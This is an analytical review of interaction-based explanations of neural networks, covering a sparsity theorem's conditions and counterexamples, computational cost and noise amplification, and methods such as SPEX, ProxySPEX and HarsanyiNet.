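Half of all the possible interactions are non-zero, and one has an effect of 46 although the output never exceeds 10.18. At a threshold of 5% of the strongest effect, 256 interactions are salient. The group has elsewhere used a threshold of 3% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input, and at that threshold all 512 non-zero interactions are salient. The same construction works for any larger n, always with p = 1.18, and gives 2^(n−1) non-zero interactions.

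λ is small because of cancellation between orders, whose signs alternate. Effects within an order don't cancel, since they all have the same sign and every η^(k) is 1 or −1. With m₀ = 10, λ is about 0.02 and δ is about 1.4, so n^(p+δ) is about 410, compared with about 15 for n^p. Theorem 2 still holds, but only because δ is large. The three conditions guarantee sparsity only if λ is also not too small, which the group's summary of the result doesn't mention.

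The group could partly reply that its noise-removal step is allowed to adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs, or about 0.41 in this example. That is enough to erase the wobble and leave ten single-variable effects, so the group's procedure would probably report a sparse explanation here. But the sparsity would come from the adjustment, which is not part of the theorem.

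Cancellation within an order is easier to produce. If one pair of variables has an effect of 1, another has an effect of −1 and no other pair interacts, then A(2) and η^(2) are both zero and the bound for second-order interactions is undefined. The two effects also cancel in the average outputs. A network could have hundreds of such balanced effects and still have smooth averages, so conditions on averages alone cannot establish sparsity. This kind of cancellation can arise in ordinary text, where some phrases in a sentence may support a prediction and others may count against it.

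### Parity, periodic functions and other exceptions

Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function whose interactions are not sparse, including outputs that contain random noise and OR relationships among many variables. Parity is the clearest case. In their example, the output u(S) is +1 when the number of variables in S is odd and −1 when it is even (with u = 0 for the empty set). A single variable has an effect of 1, and a pair has an effect of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. For three variables, the effect is the output for all three, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single variables, which is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

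An interaction of order k has a strength of 2^k − 1. With ten variables, all 1,023 interactions are non-zero, the strongest has a strength of 1,023, and 386 have at least 5% of that strength. The average outputs swing between 1 and −1, so monotonicity fails. The other two conditions also fail.

The researchers also trained a small three-layer network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. It learned 1,000 random sequences perfectly. Its measured p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 on average for the language models. Since 10^9.9 is about eight billion, the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of interactions in such a network. The appendix reports p for this network but not how many interactions it had.

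Ren and colleagues regard parity as untypical because they think it involves no inference patterns for classification. Few practical tasks are pure parity. Still, the parity rule takes one short sentence to state, so a very simple function can have almost no sparsity when expressed in AND interactions.

Their periodic example is v(x_S) = sin(Σ_{i∈S} x_i), which they say violates the order limit and monotonicity. A short calculation shows that the sparsity of its interactions depends on the size of the inputs. If every variable adds the same angle θ, the strength of an order-k interaction is at most (2 sin(θ/2))^k for angles up to 180 degrees. This bound rises with the order when θ is above 60 degrees and falls quickly when θ is small. Ten variables of 0.1 radians each have single effects of about 0.1 and pair effects of only −0.001, because the sine curve is almost straight between 0 and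 0.2 radians. The example is a problem only when the sum of the inputs covers a good part of a cycle.

Conversely, a function can break the conditions and still be sparse. Suppose the output is 1 when all ten variables are present and 0 otherwise. This function has exactly one interaction, which is as sparse as possible. But that interaction is of order ten, above the limit of M = 9. The function also fails the polynomial condition for every value of p, because its average output is zero until the last variable appears.

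The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, which fits the finding that many non-monotonic sentences had few interactions. Some language-model tasks probably don't meet the conditions. When a model completes "347 + 585 =", masking any one digit removes most of the evidence for the right answer. A few interactions might still describe such a prediction, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it.

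### How later papers use and revise the proof

The group's later papers mostly treat the result as settled. The 2026 study of fine-tuning, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, restates the three conditions and then examines 20 inputs for each pairing of model and dataset. It finds that interactions are sparse but doesn't test the conditions. The paper by Lou and colleagues also finds sparse interactions without testing the conditions. It presents the 2024 result as covering AND and OR interactions together, although Ren and colleagues proved it for AND interactions.

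*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* argues for the extension on the grounds that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if masked and unmasked variables are swapped. The paper therefore applies the proof to each part of the output separately, which is valid only if each part meets the proof's conditions. The 2024 measurements of monotonicity and p concern the whole output, and the optimiser that splits it into v_and and v_or is not constrained to produce parts that meet those conditions.

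The swap also changes what the polynomial condition requires. For AND interactions, the output must not fall too far when only a few variables are left unmasked. For OR interactions, masking a few variables must cause a reasonable share of the total drop in output. A robust network tends to meet the first requirement but have trouble meeting the second.

Suppose that keeping m of n variables preserves, on average, a share 1 − (1 − m/n)³ of the full score, so that masking half the input lowers the score by only an eighth. The AND version of the condition then holds with p = 1. In the OR version, masking m variables produces a share (m/n)³ of the total drop, which requires p = 3. With ten variables, raising p from 1 to 3 raises n^p from 10 to 1,000. The group's argument that networks cope well with hidden objects therefore supports the theorem for AND interactions but weakens it for OR interactions.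 This point comes from analyzing the extension, and no published reply addresses it.

The most substantial revision is in the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They drop the order limit and keep monotonicity, in a strict form. In place of the polynomial condition, they require the average output to change smoothly. After scaling the output so that the full input scores just under 1, they require

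|ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. They generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs for each combination of n, C and matching tolerance ε, and calculated the smallest total of net AND and OR effects that would reproduce each sequence to within the tolerance. Dividing that total by ηε gives their limit on the number of salient interactions, where η now measures cancellation across all the orders together.

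This version is better in two ways. The smallest total depends only on average outputs, so an analyst can calculate it without extracting any interactions. The tolerance also allows for small deviations like the extra 0.18 in the ten-variable example. Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance at 2% of the full score, and 0.18 is below that, so ten single-variable effects are accurate enough.

But the revision still doesn't prove that networks have sparse interactions. Zhang and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the smallest total, so one simulated sequence in twenty gives a higher value. Real networks also may not resemble a uniform random sample of sequences. Zhang and colleagues say they have not derived the distribution of η theoretically.

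Their measurements of η show how much cancellation there is. The average η was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. An η of 0.25 makes the limit four times as large as it would be without cancellation, and an η of 0.1 makes it ten times as large. The value was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language-model samples but only 86.9% of the image samples, so cancellation makes the limit at least ten times as large for about one image in eight.

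### The evidence from larger models

Direct counts of salient interactions now support sparsity better than the theorem does. Zhang and colleagues examined image networks, a network for three-dimensional objects, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model's average ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions, out of about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects in most cases. The averages showed no clear trend with model size.

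They also kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and used them to predict the networks' outputs on all masked samples. The predictions accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in those outputs. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, another 2026 paper from the group, a typical input had at most about 50 salient interactions. Researchers outside the group have also built algorithms that rely on sparsity.

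The evidence that large models meet the theorem's conditions is weaker. The 2024 figures of 84.52% to 89.87% come from tests on models with at most 7 billion parameters, using ten words per sentence and only confident predictions. Zhang and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2026 paper that both new criteria hold for most inputs. In the main text, they support this mainly by arguing that averaging over many masked samples smooths out irregularities, and they do not report the share of inputs that passed. For image networks, they tested the criteria with 13 variables, still far too few to establish how the count grows.

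The theorem also applies to only one input at a time, and none of its three conditions restricts the total number of salient interactions across a dataset. Thirty salient interactions in each of a million sentences could be thirty million different ones. Ren and colleagues argue that if each input has few salient interactions, those interactions must recur across inputs, because otherwise the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns. But the theorem doesn't rule out such a number. The experiments on transfer test whether the interactions recur.

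## The exponential cost of computing interactions, and their sensitivity to noise

Most of the group's counts of salient interactions come from inputs with about ten variables, mainly because each extra variable doubles the number of masked samples that the network must process. The table assumes, for illustration, a network that processes 1,000 masked samples per second.

| Input variables | Network evaluations | Time per input |
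|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

The remaining arithmetic takes little computation. For 20 variables, a standard algorithm turns the outputs into interactions with about ten million subtractions. But for an arbitrary function, no algorithm can avoid evaluating all 2^n outputs, because the interaction among all n variables includes each of them with a weight of 1 or −1. An error in any one output therefore changes that interaction by the same amount.

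Low-order AND interactions take much less computation. An interaction of order k needs only 2^k outputs, so an analyst can compute every AND interaction up to order three among 100 variables with 166,751 evaluations. These add up to the network's output on the complete input only if the higher-order interactions sum to zero. The group's later procedure also can't stop at order three, because it learns how to divide the output between AND and OR effects on every masked sample. In the Go study, Zhou and colleagues fitted two adjustable numbers for each masked board, which makes 2,048 numbers for ten stones and would make over two million for twenty.

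### What a choice of ten variables leaves out

One way to keep n small is to select a few variables and leave the rest as an unmasked background, as in the Go study. Another is to merge many small units into a few large ones. Ren and colleagues, for example, reduced three-dimensional objects of 2,500 points each to a handful of labelled parts.

Leaving variables in place changes the meaning of the result. If B is the set of background variables, the effect that the analyst measures for a chosen set S is

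I_B(S) = Σ_{L⊆B} I(S ∪ L),

where I on the right is the effect in the full decomposition. On a board with 40 stones, of which the analyst chooses ten, a reported pair effect is the total of 2^30 effects with orders from 2 to 32. The pair may belong to a pattern of a dozen stones, and large effects may cancel within the total. Finding few salient interactions among the ten therefore does not show that there are few among all 40.

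Merging variables into one unit hides their individual effects and the interactions between them. If an analyst treats "not good" from the earlier example as a single variable, its effect is −1.5 and the interaction of −3 disappears from the explanation. When all the points of a wheel form one variable, the explanation can't show whether the network responds to their arrangement.

The choice of units also affects order, which the group uses as its measure of complexity. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a small ball of a few pixels with a large ball of many. People find the two equally easy to recognise, but the large one is a high-order pattern because it involves more pixels. If the variables were patches big enough to contain either ball, both patterns would have order one. These limits follow from the group's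 definitions and are not objections from a published critic.

### How noise grows with order

The Harsanyi formula is also sensitive to noise, a problem that would remain even with unlimited computing power. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output contains an independent error with variance σ², the error in the interaction has variance 2^k σ². Its standard deviation is twice that of a single output's error for order two, 5.7 times for order five and 32 times for order ten. Zhou and colleagues prove the general formula in an appendix to the Go study and acknowledge that interactions can amplify small, unexplainable noise in the output.

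In the Go paper, "noise" means small variations in real data, such as changes in texture or slight deformations of an object, since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. How much the noise is amplified also depends on whether the errors in different outputs are independent. An error that shifts every output equally cancels out of all the interactions. But errors of equal size whose signs match the alternating signs in the formula add up to 2^k times the original error, or 1,024 times at order ten.

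In a hypothetical example, a network's true output is the same for all masked samples of a ten-variable input, so every true interaction is zero. Each measured output contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is small compared with the log-odds of 4.6 that correspond to 99% confidence. On average, about 700 of the 1,023 measured interactions would still have absolute values above 0.1.

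Independent noise therefore makes an explanation look dense, so it can't explain the sparse results from the plain formula. In the generalisation paper, Zhou and colleagues applied that formula to networks for tabular data and small images and found that 80–95% of the effects were almost zero. Noise is a bigger problem for the claim that a particular high-order interaction is a pattern the network has learned.

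### The group's remedy

The group's solution is to adjust the outputs before explaining them. In the Go study, Zhou and colleagues replace each output v(x_T) with v(x_T) + q_T, where q_T is a small learned correction. The optimiser that divides the output between AND and OR parts also sets the corrections, again to make the effects sparse. Zhou and colleagues keep each correction below 0.38.

That limit isn't negligible, because a correction of 0.38 to the log-odds can move White's estimated chance of winning on a masked board from 50% to 59%. The formula also amplifies corrections just as it amplifies noise. If the corrections alternate in sign, they can change an order-ten AND effect by up to 389 (1,024 × 0.38), which is enough to remove a real pattern as well as a false one.

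Zhou and colleagues computed all the AND and OR effects from the whole output, without correction, and set the limit at one hundredth of the average of the strongest 1%. The limit was about 0.38, so that average must have been about 38. As log-odds, 38 would mean odds of about 30 quadrillion to one, so large effects of opposite sign were evidently cancelling. Some of this may come from masked boards with unbalanced numbers of stones.

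*Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar error term for language models, and says AND and OR interactions may not explain the noise well. In the Go study, q_T also stands for whatever these interactions cannot reasonably explain. This definition counts some of the explanation's own errors as noise. A network's response to a masked board is part of the function it computes, even if no short list of interactions reproduces it. The group could set the limit independently by making small, harmless changes to an input and measuring how much the outputs vary. This criticism comes from an analysis of the procedure, and no published critic appears to have made it.

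The problem persists with newer models. In 2026, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* repeated the warning that a small amount of noise may significantly affect the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones, and used the same remedy.

### Unstable patterns or an unstable measure

Elsewhere the group treats the sensitivity of high-order interactions to noise as a discovery about networks. In the generalisation paper, Zhou and colleagues derive that, when the input contains small noise, an interaction's variance grows roughly exponentially with its order. They argue that this inconsistency explains why complex patterns generalise poorly.

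To test the argument, they averaged each interaction's effect over the training examples of a class and separately over the test examples. The two sets of averages were usually less similar for high-order interactions. But if high-order effects are noisier, their averages will differ more between any two groups of examples, even two random halves of the training set. Comparing such halves would show how much of the decline in similarity has to do with generalisation.

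*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a related objection, that high-order interactions might be unstable because they cover more of an image and so include more of the noise added to it. The researchers added random noise to images and, for each set of patches, divided the size of the noise by the size of the original content. The typical ratio was about the same for every order, so they conclude that the instability of high-order interactions does not come from a higher proportion of noise.

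This rules out one explanation, but the ratio concerns the input. The growth by a factor of 2^k occurs later, when the formula combines the outputs, and would occur even if every order had the same ratio. To separate the two causes, researchers could measure how much each masked output varies, calculate how much variation the formula alone would produce in the interactions, and check whether high-order interactions vary more than that. Until then, some of the reported link between high order and poor generalisation may come from the way interactions are calculated. Other evidence supports the link, including the finding that overfitted networks encode stronger high-order interactions, though greater output noise in such networks could also contribute to that.

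### A different basis for the same function

Researchers outside the group have found ways to search for interactions without listing them all. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present a method that handles about 1,000 input variables. They cite three papers from Zhang's group and rely on the idea that a few interactions drive a language model's output. They reject the group's type of interaction as the basis for a search, although they do not set out to criticise the group.

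SPEX uses the Fourier transform for functions of on-off variables:

v(x_S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T).

The coefficient F(T) multiplies +1 if the analyst keeps an even number of the variables in T, and −1 if the number is odd. For "not good", the coefficients are 1 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair, with a constant of 0. With both words kept, the signs give −1 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1.5, the correct output. The Harsanyi interactions follow from

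I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T),

which gives 4 × (−0.75) = −3 for the pair, as before. The two descriptions contain the same information, but noise affects them differently. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2^n outputs, with plus and minus signs. With ten variables and errors of 0.05, each coefficient has an error of about 0.0016 whatever its order, compared with 1.6 for the order-ten Harsanyi interaction.

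*Learning to Understand*, a 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues, showed that an algorithm could in theory search for Harsanyi interactions directly and efficiently if the interactions were sparse. Kang and colleagues now report that this algorithm fails in practice because the Harsanyi representation amplifies noise. They instead find the Fourier coefficients first and then convert them to AND interactions.

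The conversion improves accuracy only because SPEX sets most Fourier coefficients to zero, so the improvement depends on most of them actually being zero. Suppose the network's output is 1 when two particular variables are both present. Measuring their interaction directly gives an error of 0.1, while calculating it from the pair's Fourier coefficient alone gives an error of about 0.006. But the error returns to 0.1 if the analyst also includes the other 255 coefficients, which are pure noise, in the conversion formula.

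### How SPEX finds the coefficients

SPEX begins with 256 masked samples, chosen so that the unknown coefficients are grouped into 256 sums. If only a few coefficients are large, most of these will each be the only large one in its sum. SPEX must then identify which set of variables each large coefficient belongs to.

To identify the set of variables each coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the evaluations with selected variables switched between kept and masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of switched variables, so the sequence of sign changes identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code like those used in digital communication, so SPEX can identify the set even when noise corrupts some of the signs. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the sums again. The standard setting uses three such families of samples.

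This requires 16,128 evaluations for 8 to 11 variables and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000 variables. For ten variables, that is more work than evaluating all 1,024 masked samples, and it saves work only with 15 or more variables. For 1,000 variables, the number of possible masked samples has more than 300 digits.

Kang and colleagues tested the results on 10,000 new random masked samples per input. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predict. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions about texts from two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The middle column gives the best score for a method that assigns effects only to single variables.

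| Task and input length | R², single variables | R², SPEX | Coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |

Interactions clearly matter, especially for questions whose answers combine several sentences. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. But accuracy falls on long reviews, and interactions add only 0.04 for the DROP texts in the table.

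Kang and colleagues also ran a more practical check, a case study of the language model Llama 3.2 3B. The model usually failed an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. According to SPEX, many words in an irrelevant last sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, partly through a three-word interaction. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

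### Fewer evaluations with decision trees

Tens of thousands of evaluations of a large language model still take a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by using a pattern they found in SPEX results. When a set of variables had a large Fourier coefficient, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one variable did too, in 20 inputs from each of two tasks.

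ProxySPEX evaluates the model on random masked samples and trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the outputs. These trees learn nested patterns well, and a known algorithm extracts their Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. On four datasets, some with more than 250 variables per input, the results were about 15–25% more faithful than those of a model with only single-variable effects.

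The nesting fits the AND interactions of Zhang's group quite well. A single AND interaction among three variables produces Fourier coefficients of equal size for all eight subsets of those variables, whereas a pure parity rule produces a coefficient only for the full set. The nesting doesn't confirm the AND form, though, since other gradual functions may also produce it, and Butler and colleagues don't make this comparison. They credit a paper by Ren and others, probably the group's sparsity proof, with showing that transformers have sparse Fourier coefficients. If they mean that proof, they overstate its result, which holds only under certain conditions and concerns Harsanyi interactions rather than Fourier coefficients.

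The newest method of this type is ProxySHAP. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues tested it on 54 datasets, some with over 1,000 variables, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). Like ProxySPEX, it fits decision trees, but it extracts interactions without the Fourier step. It mainly estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which are weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions. Its error was lower than ProxySPEX's, often by orders of magnitude.

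Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP can correct for the difference by sampling the trees' errors, but the correction becomes less reliable as the order of the interactions increases. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n variables, the bound on the correction's variance grows like n^(k−1) divided by the number of samples. With 100 variables, a triple would need about 100 times as many samples as a pair to keep the same bound. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables. High-order interactions are therefore hard to estimate even for researchers working independently of Zhang's group; none of the paper's 66 references is by the group, although the mathematics overlaps closely.

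### HarsanyiNet

In 2023 the group proposed its own way to avoid the exponential cost. *HarsanyiNet* describes a new type of neural network whose internal units are AND interactions by construction. Each unit depends on a particular set of input variables and outputs zero if any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units, so a single forward pass provides all the interactions and, from them, the Shapley values.

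The researchers checked the Shapley values by direct enumeration, using 12 randomly chosen variables for each image, and found errors of about 10⁻⁷ or less. HarsanyiNet correctly classified 99.16% of handwritten digits and 89.34% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier network with exact Shapley values that limits each interaction to a few variables, correctly classified 20.48% of the photographs.

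These results show that a limited number of interactions can be enough for a task. The version for tabular data has 300 units, so it uses at most 300 of the 4,096 possible sets of the 12 variables in the census data. Its accuracy on that data was 84.57%, almost the same as that of a less restricted competitor. For images, an initial layer computes the features used as input variables, and the units at each image location share one set of variables. The network has ten blocks of 256 locations, so it has at most 2,560 different interactions.

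HarsanyiNet can't explain a network that already exists. A hospital that wants to understand its current diagnostic model would have to train a HarsanyiNet to replace it, and the explanation would apply only to the replacement. Training the HarsanyiNet to imitate the current model wouldn't solve this, because similar outputs do not guarantee similar interactions. The results also don't show that interactions in ordinary networks are sparse, because HarsanyiNet's design limits their number.

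### Whether cost is still an objection

Interaction-based explanations can now be computed for long inputs, but without universal matching, the group's strongest guarantee, which would still require exponential computation. SPEX and ProxySPEX instead fit a simpler function to some of the masked samples and leave some error on the rest. This resembles the kind of explanation that Ren and colleagues criticised at the start of the program, in which a readable model imitates a network's outputs.

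These methods also assume that interactions are sparse, which Zhang's group is trying to establish. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail if they are not. The evidence for sparsity is how well the list of interactions SPEX returns predicts new outputs. The length of the list is not evidence, because SPEX returns a short list whether or not the interactions are sparse. Its predictions support sparsity strongly for short reviews and moderately for long ones. For the longest reviews, 29% of the variation remains unexplained, and it could come from a few interactions that SPEX missed or from a vast number of tiny ones.

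Sparsity in the Fourier representation also differs from sparsity in Harsanyi interactions. One AND interaction among five variables becomes 32 Fourier coefficients, and a parity rule on five variables becomes 31 Harsanyi interactions. This may help explain why SPEX kept 37% of all possible coefficients for reviews of 8–15 words, although Zhang's group usually finds only tens of salient interactions in inputs of that size. When each term involves few variables, however, sparsity in one representation implies sparsity in the other. If none of the 82 coefficients for the longest reviews involves more than five words, they convert to at most 2,624 Harsanyi interactions, a tiny fraction of those possible.

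The converted interactions needn't match those that Zhang's group would measure. SPEX learns and is tested on randomly masked samples, which for a 1,000-word review nearly always keep between 450 and 550 words. The group's low-order AND interactions depend on samples that keep only a few words, and a function that predicts the model's output well on SPEX's samples may be wrong on these.

The outside results are still the best support for sparsity, because they come from other researchers and other models and don't use the group's learned baselines or output corrections. They support the general claim that fairly few combinations of inputs, mostly small ones, account for much of how a model responds to masking, but they don't confirm that the particular interactions in the group's papers are the right ones.

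A more direct test is computationally feasible. At 1,000 evaluations per second, computing every Harsanyi interaction for 100 inputs of 20 variables would take about 29 hours. Comparing the number of salient interactions among all 20 variables with the number among ten variables from the same inputs would show how quickly that number grows. The sparsity theorem cannot establish this growth rate for real networks. Running SPEX on the same inputs would show whether it finds the same interactions.

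## Whether sparse interactions show how a network reasons

Suppose that interactions were cheap to compute, that everyone accepted the baseline, and that outputs on masked samples reflected what the network had learned. An analyst could then summarise how a network responds to an input with a few dozen numbers. The group makes a larger claim, that these numbers identify the patterns the network uses to reach its answer. Its argument has four premises:

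1. The interaction effects add up to the network's output on every masked sample.
2. Only a few of the effects are large.
3. The large effects recur in other inputs and other networks, and usually push the output in the same direction.
4. Effects with these properties are the patterns by which the network reasons.

### What universal matching proves

Premise 1 is true of any function on masked inputs, including one that involves no reasoning. For example, the digits of the telephone number 3815 can stand for the outputs for a two-word input with both words masked, only the first kept, only the second kept, and both kept. The Harsanyi formula then gives a constant of 3, effects of 5 and −2 for the two words, and −1 for the pair. These add up to the correct digit in all four cases, but the −1 is not evidence of a pattern linking the words, because the digits are arbitrary.

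Mathematicians regard it as elementary that AND terms can express every function of on-off variables. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, call proving it "a straightforward linear algebra exercise". They are designing fast algorithms, not criticising Zhang's group. The group's own proofs are also elementary. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* derives the matching property for OR interactions by rearranging sums, without using any fact about layers, training or data.

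Li and Zhang tested this objection, but other papers by the group more readily treat matching outputs as evidence of meaning. Shen and colleagues write that a few extracted symbolic concepts faithfully explain a language model's score if they match its outputs on all masked sentences. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues inferred from matching and sparsity alone that interactions can count as "primitive inference patterns", before presenting any results on transfer.

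Chen and colleagues are stricter. They write that universal matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness, and they also require a pattern to appear in other networks. Their case for faithfulness rests on sparsity, transfer and discrimination (the tendency to push the output in a consistent direction). The experiments support this case, because transfer and discrimination both declined when the training data were noisy, although the sums remained exact.

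### Sparsity depends on the vocabulary

The number of interactions in a function depends on which kinds of interaction the analyst allows. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of three patches of blue sky is visible and 0 otherwise. This function is a single OR interaction, but the Harsanyi formula breaks it into seven interactions because it uses only AND interactions.

| Patches kept | Output | Harsanyi effect of each such set | Number of sets |
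|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| two | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as it should be. For m patches, the rule is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_m), where each x is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if not. Multiplying this out gives a term of strength 1 for every non-empty set of patches, so ten patches produce 1,023 Harsanyi interactions. Likewise, a single AND interaction among ten variables becomes 1,023 OR interactions.

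Ren and colleagues recognise the problem in their paper on the sparsity proof. They suggest treating the sky as a single concept and removing its OR effect from the output, after which the remaining Harsanyi interactions are likely to be sparse. This is sensible, but it adds a new type of pattern because the old type gave a long explanation.

Even with both AND and OR interactions available, some simple rules have no direct expression. For example, a rule that fires when at least five of ten variables are present is easy to state, but it has 638 non-zero effects when expressed in AND interactions alone and 386 in OR interactions alone. A mixture of the two might need fewer. Such rules are not unusual for a neural network, whose basic units add up their inputs and respond when the sum is large enough. This example comes from applying the definitions, not from a published critic.

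Erginbas and colleagues choose a vocabulary to fit the problem, using AND terms for systems such as digital circuits and metabolic networks, in which components act in known groups. For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which vocabulary suits its computation. A short list of AND and OR interactions is still useful as a compact description of the network's outputs. *Learning to Understand* reports several examples in which an AND representation was up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms.

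The same model can have short descriptions that use different kinds of patterns. In the tests by Butler and colleagues, about 200 Fourier terms, which are based on parity, were enough to describe a model. If brevity alone showed which patterns a network uses, one could conclude that the same network reasons with AND and OR patterns and also with parities.

### How the AND-OR method chooses an explanation

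To divide each output between AND and OR effects, the method in Li and Zhang's technical note introduces an adjustable number γ_T for every masked sample x_T and sets

v_and(x_T) = ½v(x_T) + γ_T and v_or(x_T) = ½v(x_T) − γ_T.

The parts add up to v(x_T) whatever the value of γ_T, so every split satisfies universal matching. With ten variables, there are 1,024 of these numbers to choose. The method computes AND effects by applying the Harsanyi formula to v_and, and OR effects from

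I_or(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v_or(x_{N∖L}),

where N∖L means that the variables in L are masked and all others kept. It then adjusts the γ_T to minimise

Σ_S |I_and(S)| + Σ_S |I_or(S)|.

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), which uses the same method, calls this a "LASSO-like loss", after a statistical technique that penalises the absolute size of a model's coefficients.

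The three patches of sky show how it works.

| Choice of γ_T | AND effects | OR effects | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | seven of strength 0.5 | one of 0.5 | 4 |
| ½v(x_T) | seven of strength 1 | none | 7 |
| −½v(x_T) | none | one of 1 | 1 |

The procedure starts from zero and should end with the single OR interaction. No split can have a total below 1, because the complete input triggers every effect and the effects must add up to the output of 1.

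The loss does not always identify a single explanation. Suppose two words each add 1 to a score, and together they add 2. The obvious explanation is two single-word effects of 1 each. But an AND interaction of 1 and an OR interaction of 1 between the words also give the right output in every case, because either word alone triggers only the OR effect, while the two words together trigger both effects. Each explanation has two effects that total 2, so the loss is the same for both, even though the words do not interact in the first explanation and form two patterns in the second.

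Such ties may help explain why Chen and colleagues found only 21% overlap between two runs on the same sentence and network. Chen's group suggests that the runs may have settled in different local minima with similar losses. But the loss is convex, so every local minimum has the same, lowest possible loss. Either many explanations minimize the loss equally well, or at least one run stopped before reaching a minimum. In the first case, any mixture of two best explanations is also a best explanation. This diagnosis follows from the form of the loss, not from published criticism.

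Chen and colleagues' remedy is to favour interactions shared by several networks. This can break some of these ties, but it means the method selects interactions partly because they transfer between networks.

### What remains to be discovered after optimisation

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity and say the critical question is whether the interactions are truly sparse in practice. The objective can produce some sparsity whatever the network has learned. With ten variables, there are about 2,046 AND and OR effects but only 1,023 outputs to match, measured relative to the output for the fully masked input. A standard result about this type of optimisation guarantees an optimal solution with at most 1,023 non-zero effects. At least half the effects can therefore be zero, even if the outputs are random numbers.

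The group's counts of salient interactions are far below that limit, and some come from the plain Harsanyi formula, which involves no optimised split, so the method cannot account for all the sparsity. But how accurately the 100 strongest interactions reproduce the outputs measures compression rather than prediction, because the researchers fitted the effects to those same outputs.

A control experiment would show how much of the sparsity comes from the loss and the average outputs alone. Researchers could shuffle the outputs among masked samples that keep the same number of variables and run the procedure again. This would preserve the average output at each level of masking while destroying any link to particular words or patches. If the real outputs gave much shorter lists of interactions than the shuffled ones, the difference would measure additional structure in the outputs, but it would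 not establish how the network reasons.

### How grouping pixels and words changes the result

The analyst also chooses how to divide an input into variables. Zheng and colleagues write that no method is universally accepted, and that no theory determines whether to use pixels or regions, or words or the smaller tokens that a language model reads. They show that different divisions produce conflicting attributions.

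One of their examples is "raining cats and dogs", which an analyst can divide into four words or five tokens, with "rain" and "-ing" separate. Suppose the whole phrase has one AND interaction with an effect of 10. With five tokens, each has a Shapley value of 2, so "raining" gets 4. With four words, "raining" gets 2.5, although the model and the sentence are the same.

Grouping can change sparsity as well. If an analyst merges the variables in a set G into one unit, the new interaction between that unit and a set R of other variables is

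Σ_{L⊆G, L≠∅} I(L ∪ R).

In the sky example, treating the three patches as one region reduces seven Harsanyi interactions to a single interaction with an effect of 1, without using OR interactions.

Zheng and colleagues trace these conflicts to interactions that include some but not all members of a group. They consider the conflicts natural and unavoidable, and do not try to eliminate them. They also propose scores for how well a group works as a unit. One score, Q, weights each interaction by the share of its variables that belong to the group. It then compares the strength of interactions containing the whole group with the strength of all interactions containing any of its members. A score near 1 means the model nearly always uses the group's variables together.

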